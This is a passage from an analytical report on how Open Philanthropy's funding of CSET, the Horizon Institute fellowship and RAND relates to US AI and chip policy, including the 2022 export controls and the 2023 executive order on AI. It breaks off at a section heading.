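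Nothing here suggests that Open Philanthropy dictated a conclusion. It had little need to, because it had chosen a director whose outlook it shared. The Washington Examiner, in an article critical of the arrangement, acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them. CSET's publications are therefore better evidence about the relationship than either party's account of it.

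Some of CSET's analysis departs far from the funder's priorities. *Outpaced*, a 2026 report, recommends ways to get American technology to soldiers faster, which a funder trying to slow an arms race would be unlikely to commission. Remco Zwetsloot and Will Hunt wrote for CSET that new limits on immigration would hamper efforts to bring chipmaking back to the United States. In the 2023 report, Murdick wrote that policy discussion could "drift toward groupthink in areas such as compute and AI governance". ("Compute" means the computing power used to build and run AI.) Open Philanthropy was one of the biggest funders of that discussion.

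Baker pointed out to Politico that some CSET researchers emphasise AI's present harms. In 2025 the governance team published work on how AI causes harm, the workforce team studied its effects on labour markets, and CSET researchers argued in the *National Interest* that companies should respect creative rights. But the centre's teams work mostly on China, military uses of AI, cybersecurity, biotechnology and the supply of skilled workers, rather than on bias or privacy. Security was CSET's mission from the start, so its researchers can choose topics freely and still seldom study the problems that critics accuse the network of neglecting.

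Toner, who became interim executive director in 2025, plans to expand CSET's work on the most advanced AI, even though Open Philanthropy's listed gifts have ended. If the money had been steering the research, one might expect that work to shrink. The staff may have cared about the subject all along, but a centre hoping for another grant from the same donor might also expand this work.

CSET's statement that it does not advocate for policies is harder to accept. In 2025 three of its researchers wrote in *The Hill* that Congress would "effectively shoot itself in the foot" if it stopped states from regulating AI. CSET's policy allows researchers to give their own assessments, which formally separates their views from the institution's, but a congressional aide who reads such an article is unlikely to care much about the distinction.

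### From a paper about chips to a rule

CSET's strongest claim to influence concerns the export controls of October 2022. Its researchers started from the fact that modern AI needs enormous amounts of computation, and therefore advanced chips. Saif Khan and Alexander Mann explained how those chips work in the CSET report *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter*. In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, Khan and Flynn (2020) argued that China was spending tens of billions of dollars on chip factories that could succeed only if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands kept selling it chipmaking machines. If all three refused, they wrote, China would find it nearly impossible to develop or maintain advanced factories for the foreseeable future.

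In January 2021, Khan published *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*, which mapped the whole industry. The most useful entries were "chokepoints", things that China needed and could buy only from the United States or its allies. In its comments to the export-control bureau, CSET listed the Netherlands as the source of 100% of the machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and Germany as the source of all their laser amplifiers and mirrors.

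Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, turned the map into a sequence of decisions:

1. The United States and its allies would stop selling China the most advanced chipmaking machines, along with certain materials and software.
2. China could then make only older chips. (At the time it was producing small quantities that were three generations behind the best.) It would have to keep buying advanced chips from abroad.
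3. The sellers could use that dependence. They would refuse chips for purposes such as military AI, the design of nuclear weapons and AI-enabled surveillance, but would broadly allow sales for peaceful commercial use.

Khan also advised against acting alone where other countries could supply the same goods.

The Commerce Department announced its rule on 7 October 2022. It was the most expansive export control action in decades, according to *A Seismic Shift*, an analysis by another Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The rule restricted China's access to high-end chips and its ability to develop supercomputers and manufacture advanced chips.

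The rule's controls on machinery resembled Khan's plan, but its controls on chips went much further. They cut off sales of the best AI chips from Nvidia and AMD, with no general exception for peaceful commercial buyers. The United States also acted before Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to matching controls. These differences count against calling the paper a blueprint for the rule.

In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, Buchanan said that the process began in 2021 with a small group of new arrivals at the White House who were convinced that computing power mattered. He named Khan, Tarun Chhabra, Chris McGuire, Teddy Collins and himself. Khan and Buchanan came from CSET, and Chhabra had co-written a CSET paper on AI and America's allies in February 2020. Buchanan recalled that many of them had already published the theory in 2019 and 2020,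 and that getting the government to act was the cumbersome part.

The claim that the publications caused the rule is an inference. Officials had other reasons to act and other sources of expertise. Just Security's *Thomas Krueger* describes an official who was already working on export controls for AI and semiconductors at the National Security Council in 2020, before Buchanan's group arrived. Khan's *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*, published in October 2020, surveyed the controls already in force. Buchanan attributes his conviction partly to research on "scaling laws", which showed that AI systems improve predictably with more computing power, and to the release of GPT-3 in 2020. The decision also needed the support of Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser. In *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus*, Ambrose (2022) called him an architect of the controls.

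Buchanan is proud of the policy and is not a neutral witness, but he had little reason to play down the theory's importance, since he had written some of it. The most plausible reading of his account is that CSET mattered less for any one report than for employing people who understood both chips and AI before most of Washington did. The same seems true of the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. Khan had recommended such incentives in January 2021, and Buchanan credits him and Chhabra with working on the law from inside the government.

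The result is somewhat at odds with the 2019 grant, which Open Philanthropy made to CSET partly because it feared a fixation on being ahead. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* quotes Sullivan's aim in September 2022 as securing "as large a lead as possible" in technologies like AI. Khan would answer that control over chips lets democracies ensure that AI is used safely. A critic could reply that cutting a rival off from chips is itself a move in an arms race.

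### Who went into government

By August 2021 former CSET staff were working at the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress, and current staff were serving as fellows in both branches. These are the best-documented moves:

| Person | Role at CSET | Government posts | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Founding director | Senior White House posts on technology and national security, March 2021 to June 2022 | Chief executive of RAND |
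| Ben Buchanan | Director of the CyberAI project | White House throughout the Biden presidency: assistant director of the science office; director for technology and national security at the National Security Council; special adviser for AI, June 2023 to January 2025 | Johns Hopkins University |
| Saif Khan | Research fellow | Director for technology and national security at the National Security Council; senior adviser to the House select committee on China; counselor to the Commerce Secretary | Institute for Progress, a think tank |
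| Andrew Imbrie | Senior fellow | State Department, on leave from Georgetown during the Biden administration | |

Legal Tech News' *The Race for AI Supremacy Is Fundamentally About National Security* (2025) gives the dates for Buchanan's last post. His other posts are listed in Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ben Buchanan* and the author notes to Buchanan and Imbrie's *The New Fire*, which also cover Imbrie. IFP's *Saif Khan* lists Khan's posts without dates, but Buchanan's account puts Khan in the White House in 2021.

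Matheny, Buchanan and Khan all moved on to other institutions. Alan Estevez, the former under secretary of commerce responsible for the October 2022 controls, had not come to government from CSET, but in 2025 he spoke at a CSET symposium and joined its new advisory board.

Documents obtained by the Washington Examiner show that Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring Buchanan into the White House. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, but the federal government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers bore the cost rather than Open Philanthropy's grants. The newspaper reported that some people still saw a conflict of interest, because the main donor to Buchanan's old employer had invested in an AI company. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and had answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

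Reimbursement settles the question of who paid him, but not the broader complaint that one donor's grantees had become colleagues in the White House, where one of them could recruit another. Employers often fill specialist jobs through personal acquaintance, and few people in 2021 knew much about both AI and chips. But the donor had helped to determine who those people were by funding the organization where several of them had worked.

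Some CSET alumni went on to recruit for government on a larger scale. Zwetsloot, who had written about immigration and chips, co-founded Horizon in 2022. According to the Washington Examiner, Horizon's senior director for programs had also worked at CSET, and Matheny sat on Horizon's advisory board for a time. Horizon has since placed some fellows at CSET.

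## How does a Horizon fellowship work?

Horizon finds people who understand AI or biotechnology, teaches them how Washington works, helps them get a post in a government office or think tank, and pays them while they work there. Remco Zwetsloot, its co-founder and director, got the idea from a hiring problem at CSET, where he studied the AI workforce and helped recruit staff in 2019. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalled that many people knew the technology very well but were risky to hire because they had no policy experience, so it was often easier to teach someone from the policy world the basics of AI. He tried to advise the technical people, but there were very few programmes he could send them to.

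### From a trial run to a separate nonprofit

Zwetsloot knew Open Philanthropy as CSET's main funder, and it agreed to try out a fellowship. He had never run a nonprofit and had no legal entity that could take donations, so the programme began as the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship, which he ran as a consultant. In January 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for a cohort of 15. The money went directly to fellows, to some of their hosts, and towards the costs of running the programme.

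This sum, which the Washington Examiner describes as Horizon's seed funding, started the fellowship. Zwetsloot set up the institute as a separate charity in 2022, and it had other money. According to Siviq's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of tax data, the institute took in $11,937,990 that year. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a list drawn from tax filings, shows two grants that add up to exactly this amount: $11,837,990 from Good Ventures and $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. Both Grantable and the Examiner date the larger grant to 2023, but Horizon already had the cash at the end of 2022.

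Horizon then had two employees, Zwetsloot and the managing director, Joan Gass, who each earned $33,750 in 2022. CSET's Helen Toner was the unpaid secretary of Horizon's three-member board. Horizon spent $9.5 million over the next two years, and the Good Ventures grant could have paid for all of that.

Zwetsloot told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that Open Philanthropy was always meant to be one of several funders. Horizon's revenue was $4.4 million in 2023 and $13.1 million in 2024. The two early grants make up about 41% of its revenue from 2022 to 2024. Nearly all the 2024 grants on Grantable's list came through donor-advised funds, which don't have to disclose whose money they pass on. Some of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends also go through such funds, so the true share from Moskovitz and Tuna could be higher. By the end of 2024 Horizon had net assets of $19.9 million, almost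 four times what it spent that year.

Horizon's fundraising policy is to refuse money from donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes. This would exclude a chipmaker that hoped to weaken an export rule, but probably not a foundation that wants officials to take catastrophic risk more seriously and asks for no particular bill.

### From application to placement

Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces Horizon's notice for the cohort that starts work in summer 2027. Applicants choose one of three tracks: the executive branch, Congress or think tanks. They generally need to show knowledge of their technology from a job, coursework, research or serious independent study, but they do not need policy experience. Selection involves written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. Applications closed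 on 30 August 2026, and Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November.

Fellows train remotely and part-time from January to March, so they can keep their current jobs. The training takes ten weeks, according to a Rutgers notice. Fellows study how the federal government works and practise writing memos and analysing policy. They then spend a weekend in Washington, where they meet dozens of people who work on technology policy.

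In April and May the fellows look for hosts. They choose where to apply, and Horizon makes introductions, comments on their applications and prepares them for interviews. Each host decides whether to take them. Most fellows receive several offers, which is not very surprising, since the host gets a full-time specialist and Horizon pays the salary. A January 2026 job notice, Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026), put the placement rate at 100%. By July the figure was "nearly 100%", so presumably at least one fellow had not found a host.

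Placements and salaries usually begin in the summer. Placements last 12 months for most fellows, with a possible second term, and six months for junior fellows. A fellow can change hosts between terms. Brian O'Neil, a 2025 graduate in biological threats, was to start at the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, and then move to the executive branch, according to Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O'Neil ('25) Enters the Policy World*. Starting at a think tank may also help a fellow meet the 90-day requirement of the Intergovernmental Personnel Act.

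During the placement, the host supervises the fellow and directs all the work. Horizon checks in occasionally to offer career advice. Zwetsloot says Horizon takes no policy positions and does not teach fellows any. If Horizon influences fellows' work, it probably does so before the placement, by choosing who gets in, what they learn and whom they meet.

### What a fellow earns and costs

For 2027 Horizon has added a senior tier for people with long careers behind them. They will typically lead projects and advise senior decision-makers.

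| Tier | Typical background | Base salary (annual rate) | First term | Possible hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Less than 3 years of full-time work, no PhD | $78,000 | 6 months | Think tanks only |
| Fellow | At least 3 years of relevant work, or a PhD | $130,000 | 12 months | Agencies, Congress, think tanks |
| Senior fellow | At least 12 years of work, with extensive leadership experience | $190,000 or more | 12 months | Agencies, Congress, think tanks |

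Everyone also gets $17,000 in place of benefits, $3,000 for professional development and, if they need it, up to $3,000 for moving to Washington.

Pay has risen quickly. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 and junior fellows $70,000. Zwetsloot explained then that Horizon wanted to pay enough not to put good people off, but not so much that it attracted people who would later refuse a government salary. The senior tier makes the second aim harder to meet, because a senior fellow would earn more than an ordinary member of Congress. Horizon may have to pay that much to attract experienced engineers, but some of them will face a large pay cut if they stay in government.

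Horizon Institute for Public Service offered its 2026 fellows a salary of $113,000, $15,000 for health care and up to $6,000 in other support, or about $134,000 in all. At that rate, the original $2.87 million would pay for roughly 21 fellows for one year or about ten for two. At the 2027 rate of up to $153,000 for an ordinary fellow, it would pay for just under 19 for one year.

This leaves out a good deal:

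- Horizon's own staff, who choose the fellows, train them and find them introductions, along with its office and legal costs
- any payroll taxes that Horizon owes as an employer
- payments to hosts, which the 2022 grant included
- the difference between tiers, since a senior fellow costs at least $210,000 a year before moving expenses

The real programme therefore cost more per person, averaging about $191,000 for each of the 15 fellows the 2022 grant supported. The cost per year may be lower, because some fellows may have stayed for longer than a year.

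Horizon has grown much bigger and was preparing 35 fellows, its largest cohort, for placement in 2026. At $134,000 each, they would cost about $4.7 million for one year, nearly as much as the whole organisation spent in 2024. Even so, the biggest obstacle to growth is staff capacity, not money, according to the job notice.

### Where the fellows work

More than 80 fellows had received full-time placements by January 2026. The funder's list for the 2022 cohort is the clearest record of how one group divided:

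| Type of host | Fellows in 2022 | Hosts in 2022 | Examples of other hosts since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think tanks and research centres | 10 | Brookings (2), Carnegie Endowment (2), Center for Health Security (2), CSIS, CSET, Nuclear Threat Initiative, Center for Democracy and Technology | RAND, Heritage Foundation, Foundation for American Innovation |
| Executive branch | 3 | Defense Department, Department of Health and Human Services, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | White House, State Department, Commerce Department, DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) |
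| Congress | 2 | Senator Martin Heinrich; a Senate Commerce subcommittee | House select committee on China, House Foreign Affairs Committee, Senator Jim Banks |

Two-thirds of that cohort went to think tanks and research centres, where the congressional and federal ethics rules for fellows do not apply. The Washington Examiner counted 15 Horizon fellows placed in congressional offices by late 2025, nine with Republicans and six with Democrats. If that count is complete, fewer than one in five fellows had gone to Congress, although those placements have drawn much of the criticism.

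Fellows' work varies. One fellow at the Department of Health and Human Services helped run a programme of free at-home tests and masks during the COVID-19 pandemic, in a new office that might otherwise have struggled to find staff. Others have studied how to audit AI tools for equity, technology infrastructure in Africa and biotechnology research in Russia. Zwetsloot chose these examples for an interview in which he answered criticism of his main funder, and none is about catastrophic risk from AI. Horizon's profiles of its fellows include some work closer to the funder's concerns. A fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee supported export controls, and another, at the Bureau of Industry and Security, researched whether such controls could reduce risks from AI and biotechnology combined.

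### What happens after the fellowship

Both of those fellows received offers to stay in government, which is what Horizon wants. Its success depends on whether its alumni stay, because government needs permanent experts of its own. The programmes are too small to supply all of them, so Zwetsloot does not regard fellowships as a long-term solution.

The published retention rates, 100% and "more than 90%", differ mostly because they define retention differently. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, gave the higher figure in its evaluation, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Horizon had then placed just over 50 fellows, and everyone who had finished was still in policy or public service. Horizon's 2025 notice for the next cohort also gave 100%, but this included alumni who had gone on to graduate programmes, such as the one at RAND's graduate school. It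 gave "more than 90%" for those in policy and government jobs. Horizon's 2026 notice uses only this narrower measure, at "over 90%".

Both figures can be true of the same people, with up to a tenth of them in graduate school. The narrower figure is more useful but still generous. "Policy" includes jobs at think tanks and other nonprofits, so the 90% includes alumni who work outside government. The notices also don't specify how long anyone stayed, so someone who took a job at the State Department and left for an AI company a year later could count as a success.

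It is also hard to know how many fellows would have gone into policy anyway. Horizon selects people who want to work in policy, and some would have found another way in. Founders Pledge, which was recommending Horizon to donors at the time, interviewed several current and former fellows. All of them felt that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, but Founders Pledge judged it too early to measure the effect on their careers with confidence.

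Some alumni have gone on to offices that matter for AI policy, including the State Department, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), the Senate Commerce Committee, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and a national commission on biotechnology. Horizon no longer pays alumni once they are on the government's payroll.

### The people Horizon helps who are not fellows

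Horizon's larger totals include people with much looser ties to it. The January 2026 job notice cites more than 1,000 people whom Horizon had supported through events, career advice and headhunting, and more than 150,000 users of its careers website. It credits the events and advice with "many dozens" of job changes. The notice also gives different counts of fellows, with more than 80 people receiving full-time placements in one place and more than 100 experts filling roles through the fellowship in another. The larger number may include some of the 35 who were still preparing for placement.

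Horizon also runs a summer workshop in Washington on AI policy. People who attended in 2025 have since worked at or had affiliations with the White House science office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the House select committee on China, according to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 to attend Horizon's AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026). An official with a link to Horizon may therefore have attended the workshop without ever receiving a salary from Horizon.

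Horizon's Career Accelerator, which began in April 2025, is a part-time remote programme for people who want to work on AI policy, from undergraduates to experienced professionals. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) sets out the terms for the cohort that started in September 2026. Over nine months, participants get a mentor, optional training, help with applications, introductions to hiring managers and notice of unadvertised jobs. They find their own posts, and Horizon does not promise them one.

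They can, however, ask Horizon for up to $100,000 each. The money can pay for courses, a move to Washington, or living costs during an unpaid or low-paid policy job. Horizon judges each request by how much it expects the money to help the person's policy career. Its examples of suitable applicants include students who want congressional internships, so Horizon could support people in government offices who are not included in counts of its fellows.

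The Career Accelerator's first two cohorts had just over 60 participants between them, and Horizon had committed about $400,000 in career grants by January 2026. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Program Director (Career Accelerator)* mentions 15 approved grants, which would make the average about $27,000 if they account for all the money. Horizon plans to take 100 to 150 participants a year and give them more than $1 million in total. The Accelerator would then have several times as many participants as the fellowship and cost a fraction as much.

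Horizon has also started programmes for people further along in their careers. The AI Rapid Response Fellowship places experienced professionals in executive branch offices without a long wait between application and placement. fundsforNGOs' *Apply Now for AI Rapid Response Fellowship (US)* (2026) describes one-year, full-time posts in AI security, cybersecurity and related policy. The AI Policy Leadership Network was new in January 2026, and Horizon listed it separately from the fellowship, so membership is not evidence that Horizon pays someone's salary.

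Horizon also gives grants to other organisations that run fellowships. Impala's *HORIZON INSTITUTE FOR PUBLIC SERVICE*, another compilation of funding data, lists $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists, $240,000 to TechCongress's foundation and $150,000 to AAAS. Zwetsloot had cited TechCongress and AAAS as the precedents for Horizon's own fellowship.

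## What part did RAND play in the 2023 executive order on AI?

RAND, which hosts some of Horizon's fellows, was more directly involved in policy than hosts usually are. Its staff helped the White House write parts of Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI of 30 October 2023. That year, Open Philanthropy gave RAND three large gifts for work on technology policy and biosecurity. RAND denies that the money affected its advice, and its critics think it has played down how much of the order its staff supplied.

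### Who normally pays RAND

RAND is a nonprofit with about 1,800 employees, according to InfluenceWatch's *RAND Corporation*. It mostly does research that government agencies commission, and it also runs four federally funded research and development centers.

Federal agencies supplied $334.2 million (71%) of RAND's $469.7 million revenue in the 2025 fiscal year, according to RAND's *How We're Funded*. Nearly all of the federal money came from defence, health and homeland security agencies. Foundations and other contributors gave $91.4 million (about 19%), and companies supplied less than 1%.

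Clients choose the subjects of the studies they commission. RAND uses gifts for subjects that are too new or too urgent to attract a client, as advanced AI arguably was in early 2023. A few million discretionary dollars can therefore affect what RAND studies more than their share of its budget suggests.

### Open Philanthropy's gifts

The first of these gifts dates from April 2023 (Good Ventures, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*), and the latest with a published amount dates from May 2025 (Good Ventures, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*).

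| Date | Amount | Purpose | Who decides how RAND spends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | A technology policy training programme; a research fund on emerging technology and security | Jason Matheny, RAND's president |
| May 2023 | $10 million, later listed as $14 million | Biosecurity research and training | Matheny |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | The training programme and research fund; RAND's graduate school; a new centre for China studies | Matheny |
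| 2024 | $2.5 million | The training programme and research fund | Matheny |
| 2024 | $5 million | Several initiatives in emerging technology | Matheny |
| After July 2024 | $6 million | The Technology and Security Policy Center | Matheny |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same four purposes as in October 2023 | Matheny |

The gifts total $46 million if the biosecurity gift counts as $14 million, the amount Open Philanthropy later listed. Tax filings, however, show that Good Ventures paid RAND $39.3 million in nine grants in 2023 and 2024, according to Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*. No combination of the listed gifts matches that sum exactly, perhaps because the filings record instalments or include gifts missing from the funder's website. RAND's 2025 donor list also includes an unrestricted gift of undisclosed size that Coefficient Giving recommended through the National Philanthropic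 Trust, which manages donor-advised funds. This gift may be one of those in the table.

The three gifts to RAND in 2023 total $26 million at the amounts first reported, or about 6% of RAND's revenue that year. Politico and Senator Ted Cruz cited lower totals that each leave out one gift. Politico's "more than $15 million" includes the April gift and the biosecurity gift, at its original $10 million. Cruz's $16 million includes the April and October gifts.

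Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* dates the $10.5 million award to October 2023, the month Biden signed the order. Most of Cruz's $16 million therefore reached RAND too late to have paid for much of its work on the order, unless RAND knew the money was coming.

Open Philanthropy already knew Matheny well from CSET when it let him choose the projects. It said his earlier work in intelligence research, at CSET and in the White House had impressed its staff.

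### The training programme and the centre

Good Ventures describes the April 2023 gift as support for "fellowships and research", so the fellows it mentions are presumably the people in RAND's training programme. Horizon's fellows at RAND are a separate group. Two of them were working on AI at RAND at the end of 2023, according to a Liberty Nation article summarising Politico's reporting. Open Philanthropy has funded both programmes, so a claim that it pays for "fellows at RAND" could refer to either group.

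Open Philanthropy gave the training programme and research fund another $2.5 million in 2024, and lists the separate $5 million gift under the same year. Open Philanthropy's later $6 million gift went to a single unit, the Technology and Security Policy Center, which works on policy for the most advanced AI, biosecurity and cybersecurity. According to Longterm Wiki, which compiles data on organisations that work on AI risk, the unit has a fellows programme and is now called the Center on AI, Security, and Technology.

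The centre's other donors with similar concerns include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on catastrophic risk. He gave it about $1 million in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center*. He also appears on RAND's list of donors for that year.

### The licensing proposal of April 2023

Jeff Alstott joined RAND from the Biden White House, where he had worked on technology at the science office and the National Security Council. On 19 April 2023 he emailed a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI to several people at the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations set up by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. He wanted Congress to pass requirements that would "constrain the proliferation" of advanced systems, and said he had already shared the proposal with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties.

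*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* revealed the email. Alstott had told its recipients that the proposal was "not a RAND report" and asked them to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". Jeffrey Hiday, a RAND spokesman, confirmed the contents and said Alstott had made the request because the document "was not yet final".

That is a plausible reason to keep a draft offline. But this draft went to 40 congressional staffers, so it could influence legislation before it was final, and people who didn't receive it had no chance to dispute it.

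Open Philanthropy made its first gift in the same month, but the timing is only weak evidence that the gift influenced the proposal. The proposal was so detailed that Alstott had probably been working on it for some time. Politico described him as a well-known effective altruist, so he may have worried about advanced AI without a donor's encouragement. The gift could still have given him more time and help to work on the issue.

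Matheny recommended licensing to the House Science Committee and in the *Washington Post*, but the idea also had prominent supporters outside RAND. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, urged Congress to adopt it, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included it in their framework for AI legislation. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security also recommended licensing. His think tank had received an Open Philanthropy grant specifically for his work.

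### Alstott's testimony in September

On 19 September 2023, Alstott testified before a Senate subcommittee on emerging threats. His written testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), describes how companies build advanced AI in three stages. A developer gathers thousands of specialised chips in one place, uses them to train a model at a cost of millions of dollars and soon billions, and then releases the model, either through a website it controls or by publishing the whole model online. Nobody can recall a model once it has been published online. Alstott therefore concluded that the government needed to oversee the hardware, the training and the release. He made four recommendations about AI and two about the companies that make DNA to order.

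His third recommendation came closest to licensing, although he did not use the word. Independent assessors would examine the most powerful models before training, during training and before release, and an unsafe model "could be held" until its developer fixed the problem. He compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviews rocket launches. When senators questioned him, he said the government could give a model "a green light or a red light", according to the hearing transcript, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023).

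He did not want a new regulator for every use of AI. The Transportation Department could handle self-driving cars, he said, and the health department could handle medical AI. But no part of the government had clear authority to stop an AI system that would predictably get millions of people killed. He wanted Congress to create that authority, and suggested it could go to an independent agency or to the departments of Homeland Security, Commerce or Energy.

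Alstott's claim about biological weapons was less well supported. He wrote that existing AI models could help nonstate groups carry out attacks that would cause pandemics. When Senator Maggie Hassan asked about the danger, he said that RAND was still working out how large it was. RAND was running an experiment to measure how much AI helped, by comparing how quickly teams with and without it could design a biological weapon, and he could not discuss the interim results. His written claim was only that AI could help, but a senator who read only the testimony could easily have thought that RAND had already established how much.

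Dewey Murdick of CSET, sitting beside him, disagreed. Murdick said the information needed to make dangerous pathogens was already very easy to get, so other measures, such as screening DNA orders, probably deserved higher priority. The two men disagreed in public about one of Open Philanthropy's main concerns, though it was a major funder of both their employers.

Politico reported that the testimony "landed with its intended audience", and quoted Senator Mitt Romney as saying that it had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". The transcript shows that Romney had said before any witness spoke that he was more terrified of AI than hopeful about it, so the testimony strengthened a view he already held. He also told the witnesses that he understood about half of their recommendations, and that even this might be an overstatement. He did not think senators could work out the details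 and draft a bill themselves, which left a lot of room for outside experts.

### From Matheny's remarks to the Politico report

In late October 2023, days before Biden signed the order, Matheny told RAND's staff that RAND had helped the White House draft it. Politico reported his remarks in mid-December, when the order had been in force for six weeks.

Politico's report gives the fullest description of RAND's role. According to Cruz's later letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Politico found that Alstott and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, which deals with AI safety and security. A RAND spokesman described a smaller role, in which RAND provided initial recommendations for some of the provisions.

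Cruz took the spokesman's statement as an attempt to play down RAND's role. An AI researcher told Politico that RAND had become an "influence operation" by being the first to recommend key provisions. If it had only helped officials put their own priorities into words, the researcher said, it would have been a "technical assistance operation".

The researcher's distinction is useful but hard to apply here. Officials might have already wanted to track the training of powerful models and asked RAND how to do it, in which case RAND would have been the first to recommend a provision that served their existing priority. Or RAND might have persuaded officials that such tracking was necessary. The public accounts do not show which happened.

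Personal connections probably made the work easier. Alstott and Matheny had both recently left the White House, and Ben Buchanan, whom Matheny had brought there from CSET, became its special adviser on AI in June 2023. It is unclear who paid for the drafting. RAND routinely advises the government, and an agency may have paid under a contract. If Matheny used Open Philanthropy's gifts instead, a private donor in effect subsidised the drafting of a presidential order.

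### Did the order adopt all six recommendations?

Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny on 13 September 2024. He asserted that the order "captures all six of the policy recommendations" in Alstott's testimony, citing both documents but not comparing them. The table compares the testimony with section 4 of the order, as published in the Federal Register (2023).

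| Alstott's recommendation | What section 4 required | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Make operators of large computing clusters (for example, more than 10,000 advanced AI chips) report them, secure them and check who is running very large computations on them | Owners had to report each large cluster, its location and its computing power. The Commerce Department had to propose rules under which cloud companies would report foreign customers who train large models, and their foreign resellers would check customers' identities | Partial. The reporting matches, but the customer checks covered only foreigners and there was no security standard for clusters |
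| Make developers of the most powerful models (for example, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations) protect them from theft and leaks | Developers above the same threshold had to tell the government how they protected their training and their finished models | Partial. Developers had to report their security but did not have to meet a standard |
| Have independent assessors examine these models before and during training and before release, with the possibility of holding back unsafe ones | Developers had to report the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The government's standards institute had to write guidelines for such tests | Weak. The order did not require an independent assessment or let anyone hold back a model |
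| Create a "safe harbor" where companies and government can share safety and security problems | No equivalent | None |
| Make companies that sell synthetic DNA, or machines for making it, check who their customers are | The White House science office had to write a framework that encouraged sellers to screen customers. Federally funded researchers would have to buy from sellers that followed it | Partial. The order relied on conditions for research funding and did not regulate every seller |
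| Require screening of all synthetic genetic material above a certain length (for example, 50 base pairs, the units of DNA) for its potential to cause disease | The same framework covered the screening of DNA sequences. The Homeland Security Department had to develop ways to test the screening systems | Partial. The order set no minimum length and again relied on funding conditions |

Section 4, where Cruz thought RAND had the most influence, adopted only parts of five of the six recommendations and left out the fourth, the safe harbor. Cruz's claim is therefore wrong if "captures" means that the order did what Alstott asked. It is closer to the truth if "captures" means that the order dealt with the same subjects, although Section 4 did not deal with the safe harbor.

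The best evidence of a connection is that Alstott's testimony and the order both set the point at which a model needs special attention at 10²⁶ operations, the total number of calculations used to train it. Alstott had described this as several times more than any earlier system had used. The match suggests a common origin, but it does not show who thought of the figure first. RAND was helping the White House around the time of the hearing, so Alstott may have taken the threshold from a draft of the order, or the drafters may have taken it from him.

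The order's threshold for computing clusters, 10²⁰ operations per second, was at least five times as high as Alstott's example. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip in 2023, could perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in a number format commonly used for training, so a cluster would have needed about 100,000 of them to qualify, or about 50,000 in a less precise format that doubles the chip's speed. The cluster threshold fits the order's other threshold, 10²⁶ operations, which a cluster at the limit would reach in a million seconds, or about 12 days, at full speed. Somebody evidently reworked the cluster threshold, but that could have been someone at RAND.

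### Ideas that others had already proposed

Several of Alstott's ideas were familiar before he testified. Romney's opening remarks at the hearing mentioned proposals to have experts test new AI systems before release and to track where powerful chips go. The other two witnesses both raised the problem of orders for dangerous DNA. Gregory Allen of CSIS pointed out that the existing rules rely on lists of known pathogens, while AI could help someone design an unlisted one. He wanted the government to fund research on how DNA companies could recognise such pathogens.

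The order also refers to earlier policy. It directed the science office to draw on existing government guidance when writing the framework for DNA screening. Its rules for cloud companies built on Executive Order 13984, which President Trump had signed on the last full day of his first term to stop foreign hackers from using American cloud services. Trump had therefore started the policy of checking foreign cloud customers more than two years before Alstott's proposal. Biden's order extended that policy to the training of AI models.

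RAND staff helped to write the order, and it included the reporting requirements that Alstott wanted. Its main omission was his strongest proposal, the power to hold back an unsafe model. Alstott had told the subcommittee that Congress needed to create that power, whereas Biden based the reporting requirements on an existing law, the Defense Production Act. The White House may have lacked the legal authority to impose licensing, or it may have disliked the idea.

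### What Cruz asked, and how RAND answers its critics

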